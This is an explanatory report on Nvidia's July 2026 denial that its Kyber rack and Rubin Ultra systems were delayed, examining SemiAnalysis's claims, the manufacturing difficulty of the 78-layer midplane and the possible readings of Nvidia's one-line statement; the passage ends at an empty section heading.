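# Nvidia's July 2026 denial of delays to Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

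## What are Vera Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Kyber, and when had Nvidia said they would ship?

In July 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run many of the leading AI models, disputed reports that its next computers were running late. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had written on 5 July that Kyber, the server cabinet Nvidia intended for its 2027 chips, would not ship until 2028. Nvidia's full reply the next day, as printed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), was "Our roadmap is intact." DIGITIMES's *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* reports that on 15 July chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters at a developer event in Tokyo that claims of a delay were "not true". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* quotes him then promising "giant amounts"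 of Vera Rubin, which is due a year before Kyber and goes into a different cabinet.

Nvidia's roadmap, its public chart of planned products and the years it means to sell them, included three items that are easy to confuse. Vera Rubin was a platform planned for 2026, Rubin Ultra was a larger chip planned for 2027, and Kyber was a new cabinet to hold Rubin Ultra.

### Dies, packages and racks

A die is one piece of silicon. The machines that print chips cannot print a die beyond a certain size, so Nvidia builds its largest graphics processing units (GPUs) from several dies. It mounts them side by side with stacks of fast memory and sells them as a single part, called a package. In its slides for GTC 2025, its annual developer conference, Nvidia (2025) described the Rubin GPU as two dies of the maximum size with 288 gigabytes of memory, and Rubin Ultra as four such dies with one terabyte. Tom's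 Hardware reported that Nvidia had cut Rubin Ultra back to two dies by the start of July 2026. The die counts below follow the four-die plan because Nvidia chose the names under that plan.

The largest AI models do not fit on one package, so the GPUs that share a model have to pass data to one another constantly. Nvidia's fast link for this is NVLink. GPUs joined by NVLink form a scale-up domain and can work almost as one processor. Data leaving the domain has to cross a much slower conventional data-centre network. For the 2026 rack, Nvidia listed 260 terabytes per second over NVLink, about nine times the 28.8 it listed for the conventional network.

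Inside a rack, NVLink runs over copper, which is cheap and reliable but works only over short distances. Huang put the useful distance at "a meter or two" in his 2025 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. GPUs linked by copper therefore have to be very close together, which is a large part of why Nvidia now designs whole racks. It sells the processors, switches, power supply and liquid cooling as one computer, called a rack-scale system.

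In a technical post in March 2026, Nvidia described that year's machine, Vera Rubin NVL72, as having 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (the general-purpose processors that work alongside the GPUs) on 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. A "spine" of 5,000 copper cables at the back, totaling more than two miles, connects the trays. The rack weighs about 4,000 pounds. To build a domain much bigger than one cabinet, engineers have to send the signals as light. Nvidia prefers to do this with co-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts inside the switch chip's package.

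### Oberon and Kyber

Nvidia calls the cabinet around that machine Oberon. It already housed the previous generation of GPUs, Blackwell, and Nvidia presents this as one of Vera Rubin's selling points because customers can put the new racks into their existing floor space.

Kyber is a new rack design. Oberon's trays slide in flat, while Kyber's blades stand upright, with compute blades at the front and switch blades at the back. Both plug into a large circuit board between them called the midplane, which replaces the cable spine and which SemiAnalysis would later blame for the delay. The firm had described Kyber in detail three months earlier, in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). It counted two chassis per rack, 18 compute blades per chassis and four Rubin Ultra packages per blade, for a total of 144 packages. Twelve switch blades carry 72 switch chips.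 One Kyber rack therefore connects twice as many GPU packages over copper as one Oberon rack, which is why customers with very large models would want it.

Nvidia had changed Kyber's internal layout since first showing the rack in 2025. That prototype had four chassis of 18 blades, with two packages on each blade, which also comes to 144. Patel and colleagues noted that the hardware displayed in 2026 was also a prototype, built around Rubin, and that Nvidia would redo it for Rubin Ultra.

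Kyber also requires changes to the data centre itself. In 2025 Huang said each Kyber rack would draw 600 kilowatts. In a blog post for the Open Compute Project summit that October, Nvidia said it would power the racks with 800-volt direct current, instead of the 415- or 480-volt alternating current that existing data centres distribute. Other companies were spending money on the assumption that such racks would arrive. More than 20 suppliers were showing equipment for the switch to 800 volts, and the manufacturer Foxconn was building a 40-megawatt data centre in Taiwan designed for it.

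### The numbers in the names

The number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs in the NVLink domain, but Nvidia has twice changed what it counts as a GPU.

Until March 2025, Nvidia counted GPUs by package, so a Blackwell package with two dies was one GPU. At GTC 2025, Huang called this a mistake and said each die would count as a GPU from then on. The 72-package Vera Rubin rack became "NVL144", and the 144-package Kyber rack became "NVL576", a figure that heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) traces to 144 GPUs times four compute dies. By GTC 2026, Nvidia was counting packages again, and its October 2025 post now opens with an editor's note about the change of brand from Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72.

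It then used both of the old numbers for other machines:

| Name | When Nvidia used it | Cabinets | GPU packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | one Oberon | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | one Oberon | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | one Kyber | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 2026 | one Oberon | 72 | 288 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2026 | one Kyber | 144 | 576 |
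| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2026 | eight Oberons | 576 | 2,304 |

The NVL576 of 2026 consists of eight racks with 72 Rubin Ultra packages each, and the racks are Oberon, not Kyber. It uses copper links within each rack and optical links between racks. Nvidia has built a working prototype, called Polyphe, from Blackwell-generation parts. Patel and colleagues expected the Rubin Ultra version to appear only in low volume, for testing.

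These names matter when checking whether Nvidia missed a date. Nvidia gave the "second half 2027" date for "Rubin Ultra NVL576" in 2025, when the name meant a single Kyber rack. That date does not apply to the eight-rack machine that now has the same name. Similarly, "Vera Rubin NVL144, second half 2026" was a date for the ordinary 72-package Oberon rack, though it can be misread as an early date for a rack of 144 packages.

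### What Nvidia had dated before July 2026

Nvidia tells customers what it will sell in three years' time, which chip companies do not usually do. Huang said in 2025 that it does this because buyers have to arrange land, electric power and capital "a couple, two, three years in advance", and he did not want to surprise them with a new system a month before it arrived. Nvidia first showed a data-centre roadmap reaching to 2027 in June 2024 and extended it to 2028 at GTC 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026).

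The main dated statements up to the end of June 2026 are these:

| Occasion | Vera Rubin | Rubin Ultra (chip) | Kyber (rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTC, March 2025 | second half of 2026 | second half of 2027 | second half of 2027 |
| Open Compute summit, October 2025 | no date | "by 2027" | "by 2027" |
| GTC, March 2026 | second half of 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Earnings call, 20 May 2026 | first shipments in Q3, ramp in Q4 | not mentioned | not mentioned |
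| Press release, 31 May 2026 | shipments from "this fall" | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The 2025 dates are the firmest. Nvidia showed one slide for Vera Rubin in the Oberon rack and another for Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack, each with the half-year when the product would ship. Huang also said both dates aloud. The presentation included no other rack for Rubin Ultra, so the chip's date was also Kyber's. The October post again paired the two, with Kyber to house 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs (counting each die as a GPU) "by 2027", which is less precise than a half-year.

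At GTC in March 2026, Huang showed a Kyber compute node, the midplane and the switch blade that plugs in behind it. The transcript Nvidia (2026) published gives no year in that passage or in the later one where he went through the roadmap. He did describe the Rubin Ultra chip as "taping out", meaning that the finished design was on its way to the factory. Nvidia's technical post from the same conference gives a date for Vera Rubin NVL72 but not for Kyber. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that the roadmap put Vera Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra and the Kyber NVL144 rack in 2027, and Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. These dates are only calendar years, and the one for the rack is second-hand.

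By then Nvidia was also offering Rubin Ultra in three sizes, NVL72, NVL144 and NVL576, and only NVL144 needed Kyber. Huang told customers who "wanted to not change anything" that the old Oberon rack would remain available. Nvidia could therefore deliver Rubin Ultra on time without Kyber, whereas the version announced in 2025 had required it.

Nvidia did not repeat its 2027 dates for Rubin Ultra and Kyber on its May earnings call. The official transcript, Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), does not mention Rubin Ultra, Kyber or Feynman. The closest remark came from Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, who said the company's annual product cadence was unmatched. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, wrongly credited Nvidia's chief executive with saying on the call that Rubin Ultra would follow by 2027 and Feynman by 2028. Those years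 come from the March roadmap, which also gave the last public date for Kyber before the dispute, "2027".

Kress did give dates for Vera Rubin. Production shipments would start in Q3, the ramp would continue in Q4, and Q1 of the following year would be "very big". She did not say whether these were fiscal or calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January, so its third quarter runs from late July to late October 2026, while the calendar quarter runs from July to September. She more likely meant fiscal quarters. Elsewhere on the call the speakers used bare quarter names for fiscal quarters, as when Kress gave the Q1 supply figures, and she said "calendar 2027" when she meant the ordinary year in a revenue forecast. Her phrase "second half of this year" fits either reading, and Mujtaba took the quarters to be calendar ones. The two readings differ by about four weeks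 at each end, so a first shipment in mid-October would be on time under the fiscal reading and late under the calendar one. On the fiscal reading, the "very big" quarter is roughly February to April 2027.

Huang had already pointed to the same quarter in 2025, when he told Bloomberg to expect the platform in "about Q3 time frame" of the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch* (2025) took this to mean the third quarter of 2026.

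In its press release of 31 May, Nvidia (2026) said that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would begin "this fall". This moved the start slightly later, or at least made it more specific. Fall begins in September at the earliest on any usual definition, so the statement is consistent with the fiscal third quarter but rules out its first month. The announcement covers the Vera Rubin platform, meaning the NVL72 rack and its companion racks for storage, networking and other work.

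"Full production" is an ambiguous phrase. Nvidia had already used it to describe Vera Rubin NVL72 in the March technical post, more than two months before announcing that the platform was ramping into full production and about half a year before the promised shipments. Huang had also said in March that a first rack was running at Microsoft, but he was talking about early samples. A statement that Vera Rubin is in production can therefore be true for many months before customers receive it in quantity.

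Nvidia did not guarantee any of these dates. Its May release ends with the usual notice that the timing of the products described is "subject to change" at the company's sole discretion, and that it accepts no liability for a delay.

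## What did SemiAnalysis report, and why is Kyber's midplane hard to make?

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter about chips and data centres and sells more detailed research to cloud companies, chip companies and AI labs. It reported the Kyber news in six short posts on X on Sunday, 5 July 2026, US time, when it was already Monday morning in Asia. CNBC covered the posts the next day, and other outlets based their stories on either the posts or CNBC's report. The fullest account is *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese-language article by 龙 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

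The posts contained five claims about Nvidia's racks:

1. Kyber NVL144 has slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028.
2. The cause is the midplane, which is still too hard to manufacture.
3. Nvidia has cancelled NVL72x2, a fallback that joined two Oberon racks, because customers objected to it.
4. NVL576, the eight-rack system with optical links, will probably slip too, or ship only in low volume.
5. Nvidia has no proven way left to give Rubin Ultra a larger scale-up domain in 2027 than one Oberon rack provides.

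The first claim has two parts, the year and the length of the delay, and one could be true without the other. Nvidia's firmest date for a Kyber rack was the second half of 2027, so a slip of more than 12 months means the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If Kyber moved from December 2027 to January 2028, SemiAnalysis would be right about the year but wrong about the length of the delay. The fifth claim depends on the others, and it would be false if Kyber shipped in 2027, even if Nvidia did cancel NVL72x2 and NVL576 is late.

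The reported delay concerns racks, and no account of the posts has SemiAnalysis saying that the Rubin Ultra chip would be late. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the 2026 Vera Rubin racks were not part of the delay either, because they use the existing Oberon cabinet. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to fill the gap by selling many more Oberon racks. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, the firm forecast data-centre computing revenue 20% above Wall Street's estimates for the second half of Nvidia's fiscal 2027. But that period ends in January 2027, before Kyber was due on any schedule, so the forecast doesn't measure what a late Kyber would cost.

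Investors sold shares in companies that make circuit boards and their materials. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that shares fell on the Monday by up to 10% at Ibiden in Japan, 18% at Kingboard Laminates in Hong Kong and 11% at Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. Nvidia was down less than 0.1% in premarket trading. Kingboard had gained more than 470% that year and Samsung Electro-Mechanics more than 600%. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that analysts saw mostly profit-taking, so the falls are poor evidence that SemiAnalysis was right.

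### The board that replaces the cables

Kyber's midplane does the job of Oberon's cable spine. Patel and colleagues counted two midplanes in each rack, one per chassis.

Those boards have to hold 10,368 pairs of wires for NVLink, based on Patel and colleagues' figure of 72 pairs for each of the rack's 144 Rubin Ultra packages. Each pair carries one fast electrical signal. Trade accounts, including those by Tom's Hardware and 龙, say that a cabled Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables, which fits if they count the two wires of each pair separately. Nvidia seems to count each pair as one cable, because it gives a figure of 5,000 cables for the Vera Rubin rack, where 72 GPUs with 72 pairs each would need 5,184 pairs. Counted that way, Kyber would need about twice as many cables as the current rack, not four times as many.

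A signal leaving a GPU in Kyber first crosses the compute blade to a connector at the blade's rear edge. The connector's pins carry it into the midplane, where it goes down a copper-lined hole to one of the board's internal layers. It runs along that layer and comes up through another hole to a connector on the far side, where a switch blade plugs in. The last stretch to the switch chip is too long for wiring printed on a board, according to Patel and colleagues, so Nvidia uses short "flyover" cables inside the switch blade. To reach another GPU, the signal then makes a similar trip in reverse.

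The sideways wiring inside the midplane is difficult to route. A Kyber rack has 72 switch chips with 144 links each and 144 GPUs with 72 links each, so every GPU has one link to every switch chip. The 72 pairs that enter the midplane at one GPU's connector therefore have to fan out to twelve switch blades, with six pairs going to each. Each midplane has to hold this wiring for 72 GPUs.

The orientation of the blades makes the midplane harder to make. Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, noticed that the front and rear blades both stood upright in the 2025 prototype, although Nvidia's name for the part, the orthogonal backplane, suggests that they cross at right angles. He contrasted this with the Cray EX supercomputer, whose compute blades do meet the switch blades at right angles and need no midplane between them. The 2026 switch blade is tall enough to plug into both midplanes,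 so it must stand upright too. A compute blade at the left edge of Kyber has to reach a switch blade at the right edge, so its traces (the flat copper lines that serve as wires on a board) have to cross thousands of others. Traces that cross must be on different layers. Designers also add layers of plain copper between the signal layers to shield them from one another.

ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* describes a 2025 prototype with 18 columns and four rows of connectors. Lockwood estimated that each connector has 152 pins, or almost 11,000 on one face of the board, and worried that technicians would bend some of them when they pushed a blade in. Makers of blade servers have used midplanes for years, but they had to cut holes in them to let cooling air through. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia can fill the entire board with connectors because liquid cools all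 of Kyber.

The midplane helps Nvidia mainly in assembly. A factory can plug blades into a board much faster than it can install and check thousands of cables, and heise online reported that the design should shorten installation considerably. 龙 also repeats a claim that cables would weaken the signal too much. That claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's use of flyover cables, which it chose because a printed trace would weaken the signal more.

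Vera Rubin NVL72 also has a part called a "PCB midplane" (printed circuit board), but it is a different, much smaller board inside each compute tray that connects the processors to the network cards at the front. The racks Nvidia described as in production in March 2026 already had it. It does not carry NVLink traffic between trays, so its success does not show whether Kyber's midplane will work.

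### Why copper at this speed needs a precise board

Patel and colleagues put the speed of each pair at 200 gigabits per second. Engineers usually send two bits in each pulse at these speeds, so each pulse would last about a hundred-billionth of a second. In that time a signal moves less than two millimetres along a circuit board. Over such distances a trace carries a train of waves, which small irregularities disturb, rather than behaving like a simple wire that is either on or off.

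The most important property is impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along the trace. It depends on the width and thickness of the copper, the gap between the two traces of a pair, and the thickness and composition of the insulation around them. Wherever the impedance changes, part of the wave is reflected. If the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, the reflected share of the voltage is (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁). A 5% increase in impedance reflects about 2.4% of the voltage, and a 20% increase reflects about 9%.

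Even a 2.4% reflection matters because a signal in Kyber meets many of them, at every connector, hole and uneven stretch of trace. Part of each echo reflects forward again and overlaps a later pulse. Kyber's links are also unusually sensitive to echoes because they carry signals in both directions over the same pair at the same time. Each chip has to detect a faint incoming signal while sending a strong one, and any echo of its own transmission mixes with that incoming signal.

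Kyber's midplane therefore needs a tight tolerance, which Tom's Hardware gives as 5%, compared with the 10% common for ordinary boards. The article also describes the links as "448 Gb/s-class", more than twice the speed in SemiAnalysis's March report. The two figures may describe the same link, because the raw rate, including error-correction bits, is about 224 gigabits per second in each direction, or 448 in total. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that Nvidia had not managed to send 448 gigabits per second in a single direction.

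Signals also lose energy to the copper and the insulation as they travel. Board makers can reduce the loss to the insulation by using better materials, and 龙 lists those the midplane supposedly uses: a top-grade laminate known as M9, quartz cloth in place of ordinary glass, and PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans. These materials are difficult to manufacture with, especially PTFE, which is so soft and slippery that it is hard to drill cleanly and bond to copper.

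### Seventy-eight layers

According to the most widely repeated description, the midplane has three 26-layer sections, which the manufacturer presses together into one 78-layer board close to a square metre in area. Traces and the gaps between them are at most 25 micrometres wide, about a third the width of a human hair.

These figures are poorly sourced. Tom's Hardware credits unnamed "trade analyses" and 龙 credits an unnamed technical analysis, but neither attributes the figures to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's descriptions of the board give no layer count, and neither do Lockwood and ServeTheHome, who both photographed a prototype. The 25-micrometre figure looks doubtful for long traces, because thin traces lose more of the signal and manufacturers normally keep such fine wiring for short distances. A board with links this dense must have many layers, but the figure of 78 comes from the trade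 press and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

Each extra layer makes the board harder to build. The factory etches the layers separately, stacks them and presses them together under heat. The sheets stretch and shrink slightly by different amounts as they cure, and a drill then has to hit the right spot on every layer that a hole is meant to connect. Alignment errors increase with the size of the board and the number of layers.

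The holes get deeper, and the factory has to line each one evenly with copper, which becomes difficult when a hole is many times deeper than it is wide. The unused part of the lining also causes problems. If a signal enters at the front and leaves at layer 20, the copper below layer 20 is a dead end, and some of the signal travels down it and reflects back. A dead end only about a millimetre long resonates close to the highest frequencies that a 200-gigabit link uses. Manufacturers therefore drill out the unused lining from the other side, to a precise depth, in thousands of holes.

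Finally, nobody can repair an internal layer once the board is pressed, so one bad trace there can ruin the whole board.

Small failure rates in each layer add up across the board. To illustrate with invented success rates, not Nvidia's, suppose each of 78 layers independently comes out right 99% of the time. The share of good boards is then 0.99^78, or about 46%. With two midplanes per rack, the factory would have to start between four and five boards for every rack it shipped. If each layer instead succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 92% of the boards would be good, so a small improvement per layer can make the midplane practical to manufacture.

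The same arithmetic suggests a reason to build the board in three sections. At 99% per layer, about 77% of the 26-layer sections would be good. If the factory can test each section before the final pressing, it can discard the bad ones instead of wasting two good sections on a bad third. It still has to line up and join three thick slabs at the end, and a failure at that step is the most expensive. Real defects also tend to cluster, so a factory's results wouldn't match these percentages exactly.

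SemiAnalysis wrote only briefly about the problem. The Next Web quotes it as saying that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". The news reports were more definite. The Next Web wrote that Nvidia could not yet build the board at scale, and The Decoder wrote that the board was extremely difficult to produce without defects. SemiAnalysis's phrase could mean that too few boards pass inspection, that boards pass but the signals are too weak, or that boards work at first and fail after months of heating and cooling. The type of problem matters for the schedule, because Nvidia can afford to scrap many boards, but engineers would have to rework a design that does not carry the signal.

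### The alternatives to Kyber

Without Kyber, Nvidia could still make a larger domain by joining Oberon racks together. NVL72x2 was supposed to do this with copper links, by placing two racks back to back. Copper has a short reach, and an Oberon rack's NVLink cables are at the rear, so this layout would put the two sets of cables as close together as possible. The result would have had 144 GPU packages, as many as Kyber.

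It would also have been awkward to service, because technicians normally work on a rack from both the front and an aisle behind it, and the backs of these two racks faced each other. SemiAnalysis said that cloud companies and operators of very large data centres objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden", and that Nvidia dropped the idea.

Nvidia had never announced NVL72x2. It was not among the three sizes of Rubin Ultra system that Nvidia listed in March, so outsiders have no public plan to check the cancellation against. Even if Nvidia did cancel it, the decision may not be final. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026), Nvidia initially dropped a similar two-rack design, NVL36x2, in the Blackwell generation, but its partners ended up building it.

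The other way to join Oberon racks is with optical links, as in NVL576. (Quartz mistakenly describes NVL576's eight racks as Kyber racks.) Nvidia could do this with pluggable optics, separate modules that slot into a switch, as it does in its Polyphe prototype. Patel and colleagues had earlier sketched such a system for the Blackwell generation and concluded that the modules would make it far too expensive. They thought Nvidia was much more likely to use co-packaged optics for a product sold in quantity.

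Nvidia already offers co-packaged optics in Spectrum-6, a switch for the conventional data-centre network, which Huang said in his March keynote was in production (NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026)). NVL576 needs an NVLink switch with optics built in, which is a separate product. SemiAnalysis does not expect one to be ready before the Feynman generation, which Nvidia's roadmap puts in 2028. Huang similarly said in the keynote that with Feynman, Nvidia would scale up with both copper and co-packaged optics "for the first time".

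So the fourth claim added little to SemiAnalysis's March forecast of low volumes, and by June the firm was reportedly even more pessimistic. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, relaying another outlet's summary, reported that SemiAnalysis expected mass production of co-packaged optics to slip to 2028 or 2029. The firm reportedly cited cost and the difficulty of attaching the optical parts reliably and combining them with the switch chip.

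According to the same item, SemiAnalysis reportedly said that large-scale shipments of 800-volt power equipment, which Nvidia designed Kyber around, had also moved to 2028. If the report is accurate, Kyber had a second possible obstacle to a high-volume launch in 2027, separate from the midplane. However, the evidence is third-hand, and the July posts cited only the midplane as the cause of the reported delay.

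With Polyphe, Nvidia has shown that it can join 576 GPUs in a laboratory, but not that it can sell such a system at a price customers would pay. SemiAnalysis's fifth claim, based on the phrase "no proven solution", is therefore reasonable as a claim about products, but wrong if it means the technology has not been shown to work at all.

### The two-die Rubin Ultra

About a week before the Kyber posts, SemiAnalysis also claimed that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies because of "manufacturing execution concerns" and kept only a version with two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. The two-die version would have about half the computing power and eight stacks of memory instead of sixteen. Tom's Hardware called the information unofficial and asked Nvidia for comment, but the article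 does not include a response.

This claim has better support than the one about Kyber because others had made it earlier. On 1 April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) summarised a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that factories were planning for two dies. According to the newspaper, a four-die package would have been 7.5 to 8 times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, which would have raised costs and reduced the share of good parts. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, collected similar rumours that low yields and warping were the reasons for using two dies. All of this is still unofficial, but the engineering explanation is plausible.

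Reports disagree about what customers would lose. SemiAnalysis wrote of half the performance. Zuhair, a reporter at the hardware site Wccftech, wrote that there would be no reduction, because Nvidia would mount the dies in a "2+2" arrangement, as separate packages on the same board. Mujtaba made a similar argument and pointed out that the blade Huang showed in March had room for four packages. Counting the dies explains most of the disagreement:

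| Kyber design | Blades per rack | Packages per blade | Dies per package | Dies per blade | Dies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 72 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 576 |
| 2026 layout, four-die package | 36 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 576 |
| 2026 layout, two-die package | 36 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 288 |

Unless Nvidia fits twice as many packages into the cabinet, a Kyber rack with the two-die chip has half the silicon Nvidia had promised. The optimistic reading is correct for a single blade, since one with four of the smaller packages has as many dies as a blade from the 2025 prototype, but the 2026 rack has half as many blades.

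The redesign may have made the chip easier to build, but it probably didn't make the rack's midplane any easier. If each package keeps its 72 pairs, the midplane still has to carry the same number of links at the same speed.

### The evidence behind the claims

Accounts of the July posts mention no named source, internal document or test data. SemiAnalysis did not say how many midplanes pass inspection, which company makes them, or how the delay came to more than 12 months. Firms that get their information from suppliers often omit such details, because the suppliers could lose a contract for talking, but outsiders then cannot verify the claims. The news reports are not independent confirmation, since they all go back to the same six posts. Nvidia's one-line reply did not mention the midplane.

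The closest thing to separate reporting came from Taiwan, where much of the hardware is made. On 7 July, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources there thought the issue was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap or market dominance. They were judging the consequences of a delay for Nvidia's chips, so their view neither confirms nor contradicts what SemiAnalysis wrote about the rack.

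The best reason to take SemiAnalysis's claim of a delay seriously is that Kyber's wiring was still unfinished in the firm's March report, written before it had any delay to announce. The switch blade on display that month had twelve connectors, but Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have six denser ones. Nvidia was still trying to reduce signal loss between the switch chip and the midplane, and was telling suppliers to prepare for copper cables attached directly to the chip's package. Changes like these affect what plugs into the midplane and how much signal reaches it. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia was making them about fifteen months before the start of the second half of 2027, when it had said Kyber would ship.

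## What did Nvidia say in the week after the report?

Nvidia responded publicly to SemiAnalysis on Monday 6 July, when a spokesperson emailed reporters a single sentence. The same week, Huang and two colleagues met investors privately in California at meetings hosted by Morgan Stanley, and an analyst at the bank wrote a note about the meetings. Nvidia reportedly went further in private than in its public statement, saying that Rubin Ultra would still ship in 2027 but that the company was replacing the original design of the Kyber rack.

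### The sentence of 6 July

The spokesperson wrote, "Our roadmap is intact." 李 reports in *英伟达回应新一代AI服务器系统延期发布传闻*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that news of the email first appeared around the middle of the US trading day. That agrees with a one-line item from the newswire Cailian Press, reproduced in 东方财富网's *英伟达回应AI服务器架构延后的报道* (2026) and timed at 00:14 on 7 July in Beijing. It was then 12:14 p.m. on Monday, 6 July, in New York, so Asian outlets date the statement a day later than American ones.

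Nvidia replied to SemiAnalysis's post on X in under a day. The post's ID number, which encodes the time, dates it to about 5 p.m. New York time on Sunday, and the first reports of the reply appeared about nineteen hours later.

The broker XTB (2026) wrote that Nvidia's representatives had commented to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware asked Nvidia for comment when it first ran the story and added the sentence to its article at 4:10 p.m. Pacific time, about seven hours after the first reports. It also sent follow-up questions, but Nvidia gave no further details. 李 likewise notes that the company disclosed nothing about Kyber's progress and did not confirm a delay. On 15 July Tom's Hardware was still quoting the same four words as Nvidia's position on the rack.

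There is no good evidence that Nvidia used the phrase "chip roadmap", although the headline of Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*, puts "Chip Roadmap Is Intact" in quotation marks. Mujtaba doesn't report that Nvidia told Wccftech, the site that published the article, anything. He relies on a post by Walter Bloomberg, an X account that relays news headlines, which read "NVIDIA SAYS AI CHIP ROADMAP REMAINS INTACT". That is a paraphrase, and whoever wrote it probably added "AI chip" to explain to investors what sort of roadmap it was. Tom's Hardware, 李 and LongPort, a brokerage app with a news feed, all quote the spokesperson directly, without the word "chip".

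The extra word matters because a chip roadmap would leave out the racks, which SemiAnalysis had written about. The Next Platform pointed out that the Nvidia roadmap Huang presented in March 2026 explicitly showed how the Oberon and Kyber racks would develop, alongside the processors and network chips. On the plainest reading, "our roadmap" therefore covers Kyber.

Translators made the sentence stronger. Cailian Press and 李 both translated "intact" with a Chinese phrase meaning that the roadmap stays unchanged. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, wrote in English that Nvidia had said its "product roadmap remains unchanged". A company that postponed a product by six months, or swapped one rack for another, might still consider its roadmap intact, but it would have a much harder time calling it unchanged.

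A headline writer also probably misattributed an analyst's phrase to Nvidia. The headline, on one repost of a story by Zhitong Finance, a Chinese news service, had Nvidia calling the report "attention-grabbing noise". LongPort's English version of the story attributes only the roadmap sentence to the spokesperson, and XTB wrote on the day that "some analysts" had dismissed the reports as "noise".

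### What the sentence could mean

Nvidia said its roadmap was intact but didn't say which version it meant. Tom's Hardware pointed this out as soon as it received the reply. Nvidia might have meant its original hardware and delivery dates, or an updated plan that had already changed some of them. It might also have meant mainly its chips, without ruling out changes to the racks. The table compares these possibilities with the five claims SemiAnalysis made.

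| SemiAnalysis's claim | If Nvidia meant the original products on the original dates | If Nvidia meant that the chips were on time | If Nvidia meant a plan it had already revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kyber NVL144 slips by more than 12 months, to 2028 | Contradicted | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
| 2. The midplane is still too hard to manufacture | Contradicted only as a cause of delay | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
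| 3. Nvidia has cancelled NVL72x2 | Not contradicted | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
| 4. NVL576 will probably slip, or ship in low volume | A slip is contradicted, low volume is not | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
| 5. Nvidia has no proven way to go beyond one Oberon rack's domain in 2027 | Contradicted | Not contradicted | Contradicted only if the new plan has another large system in 2027 |

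If Nvidia meant the original products on the original dates, Kyber would ship in 2027, and SemiAnalysis would be wrong about the two things customers care about most, the date of the rack and the size of the domain they could buy that year. But much of the report could still be true. Nvidia could be having serious trouble with the midplane and still expect to fix it in time. It had never put NVL72x2 on a public roadmap, so cancelling that design would not change the roadmap. A roadmap gives years but not quantities, so a handful of NVL576 systems in 2027 would be consistent with both Nvidia's plan and SemiAnalysis's forecast.

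If Nvidia was talking about chips, its denial contradicted none of the five claims, which are all about racks. The denial could have been sincere, since Rubin Ultra no longer depended on Kyber.

Nvidia's statement is hardest to check if it refers to a revised roadmap. Nvidia could have moved Kyber to 2028 in June, told its suppliers, and then truthfully said in July that its current roadmap was intact. Outsiders couldn't test that statement without seeing the revised roadmap. It would conflict with SemiAnalysis's report only if the revised roadmap included another system for 2027 with more than 72 GPU packages in one domain.

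Tom's Hardware took a middle position in its 15 July article. It took the sentence to mean that Nvidia would be able to offer the products on its roadmap, but thought it left open whether they were still on their announced dates. That reading would rule out Nvidia abandoning Kyber, but it wouldn't contradict SemiAnalysis, which had said only that Kyber was late.

### Why outlets disagreed about whether it was a denial

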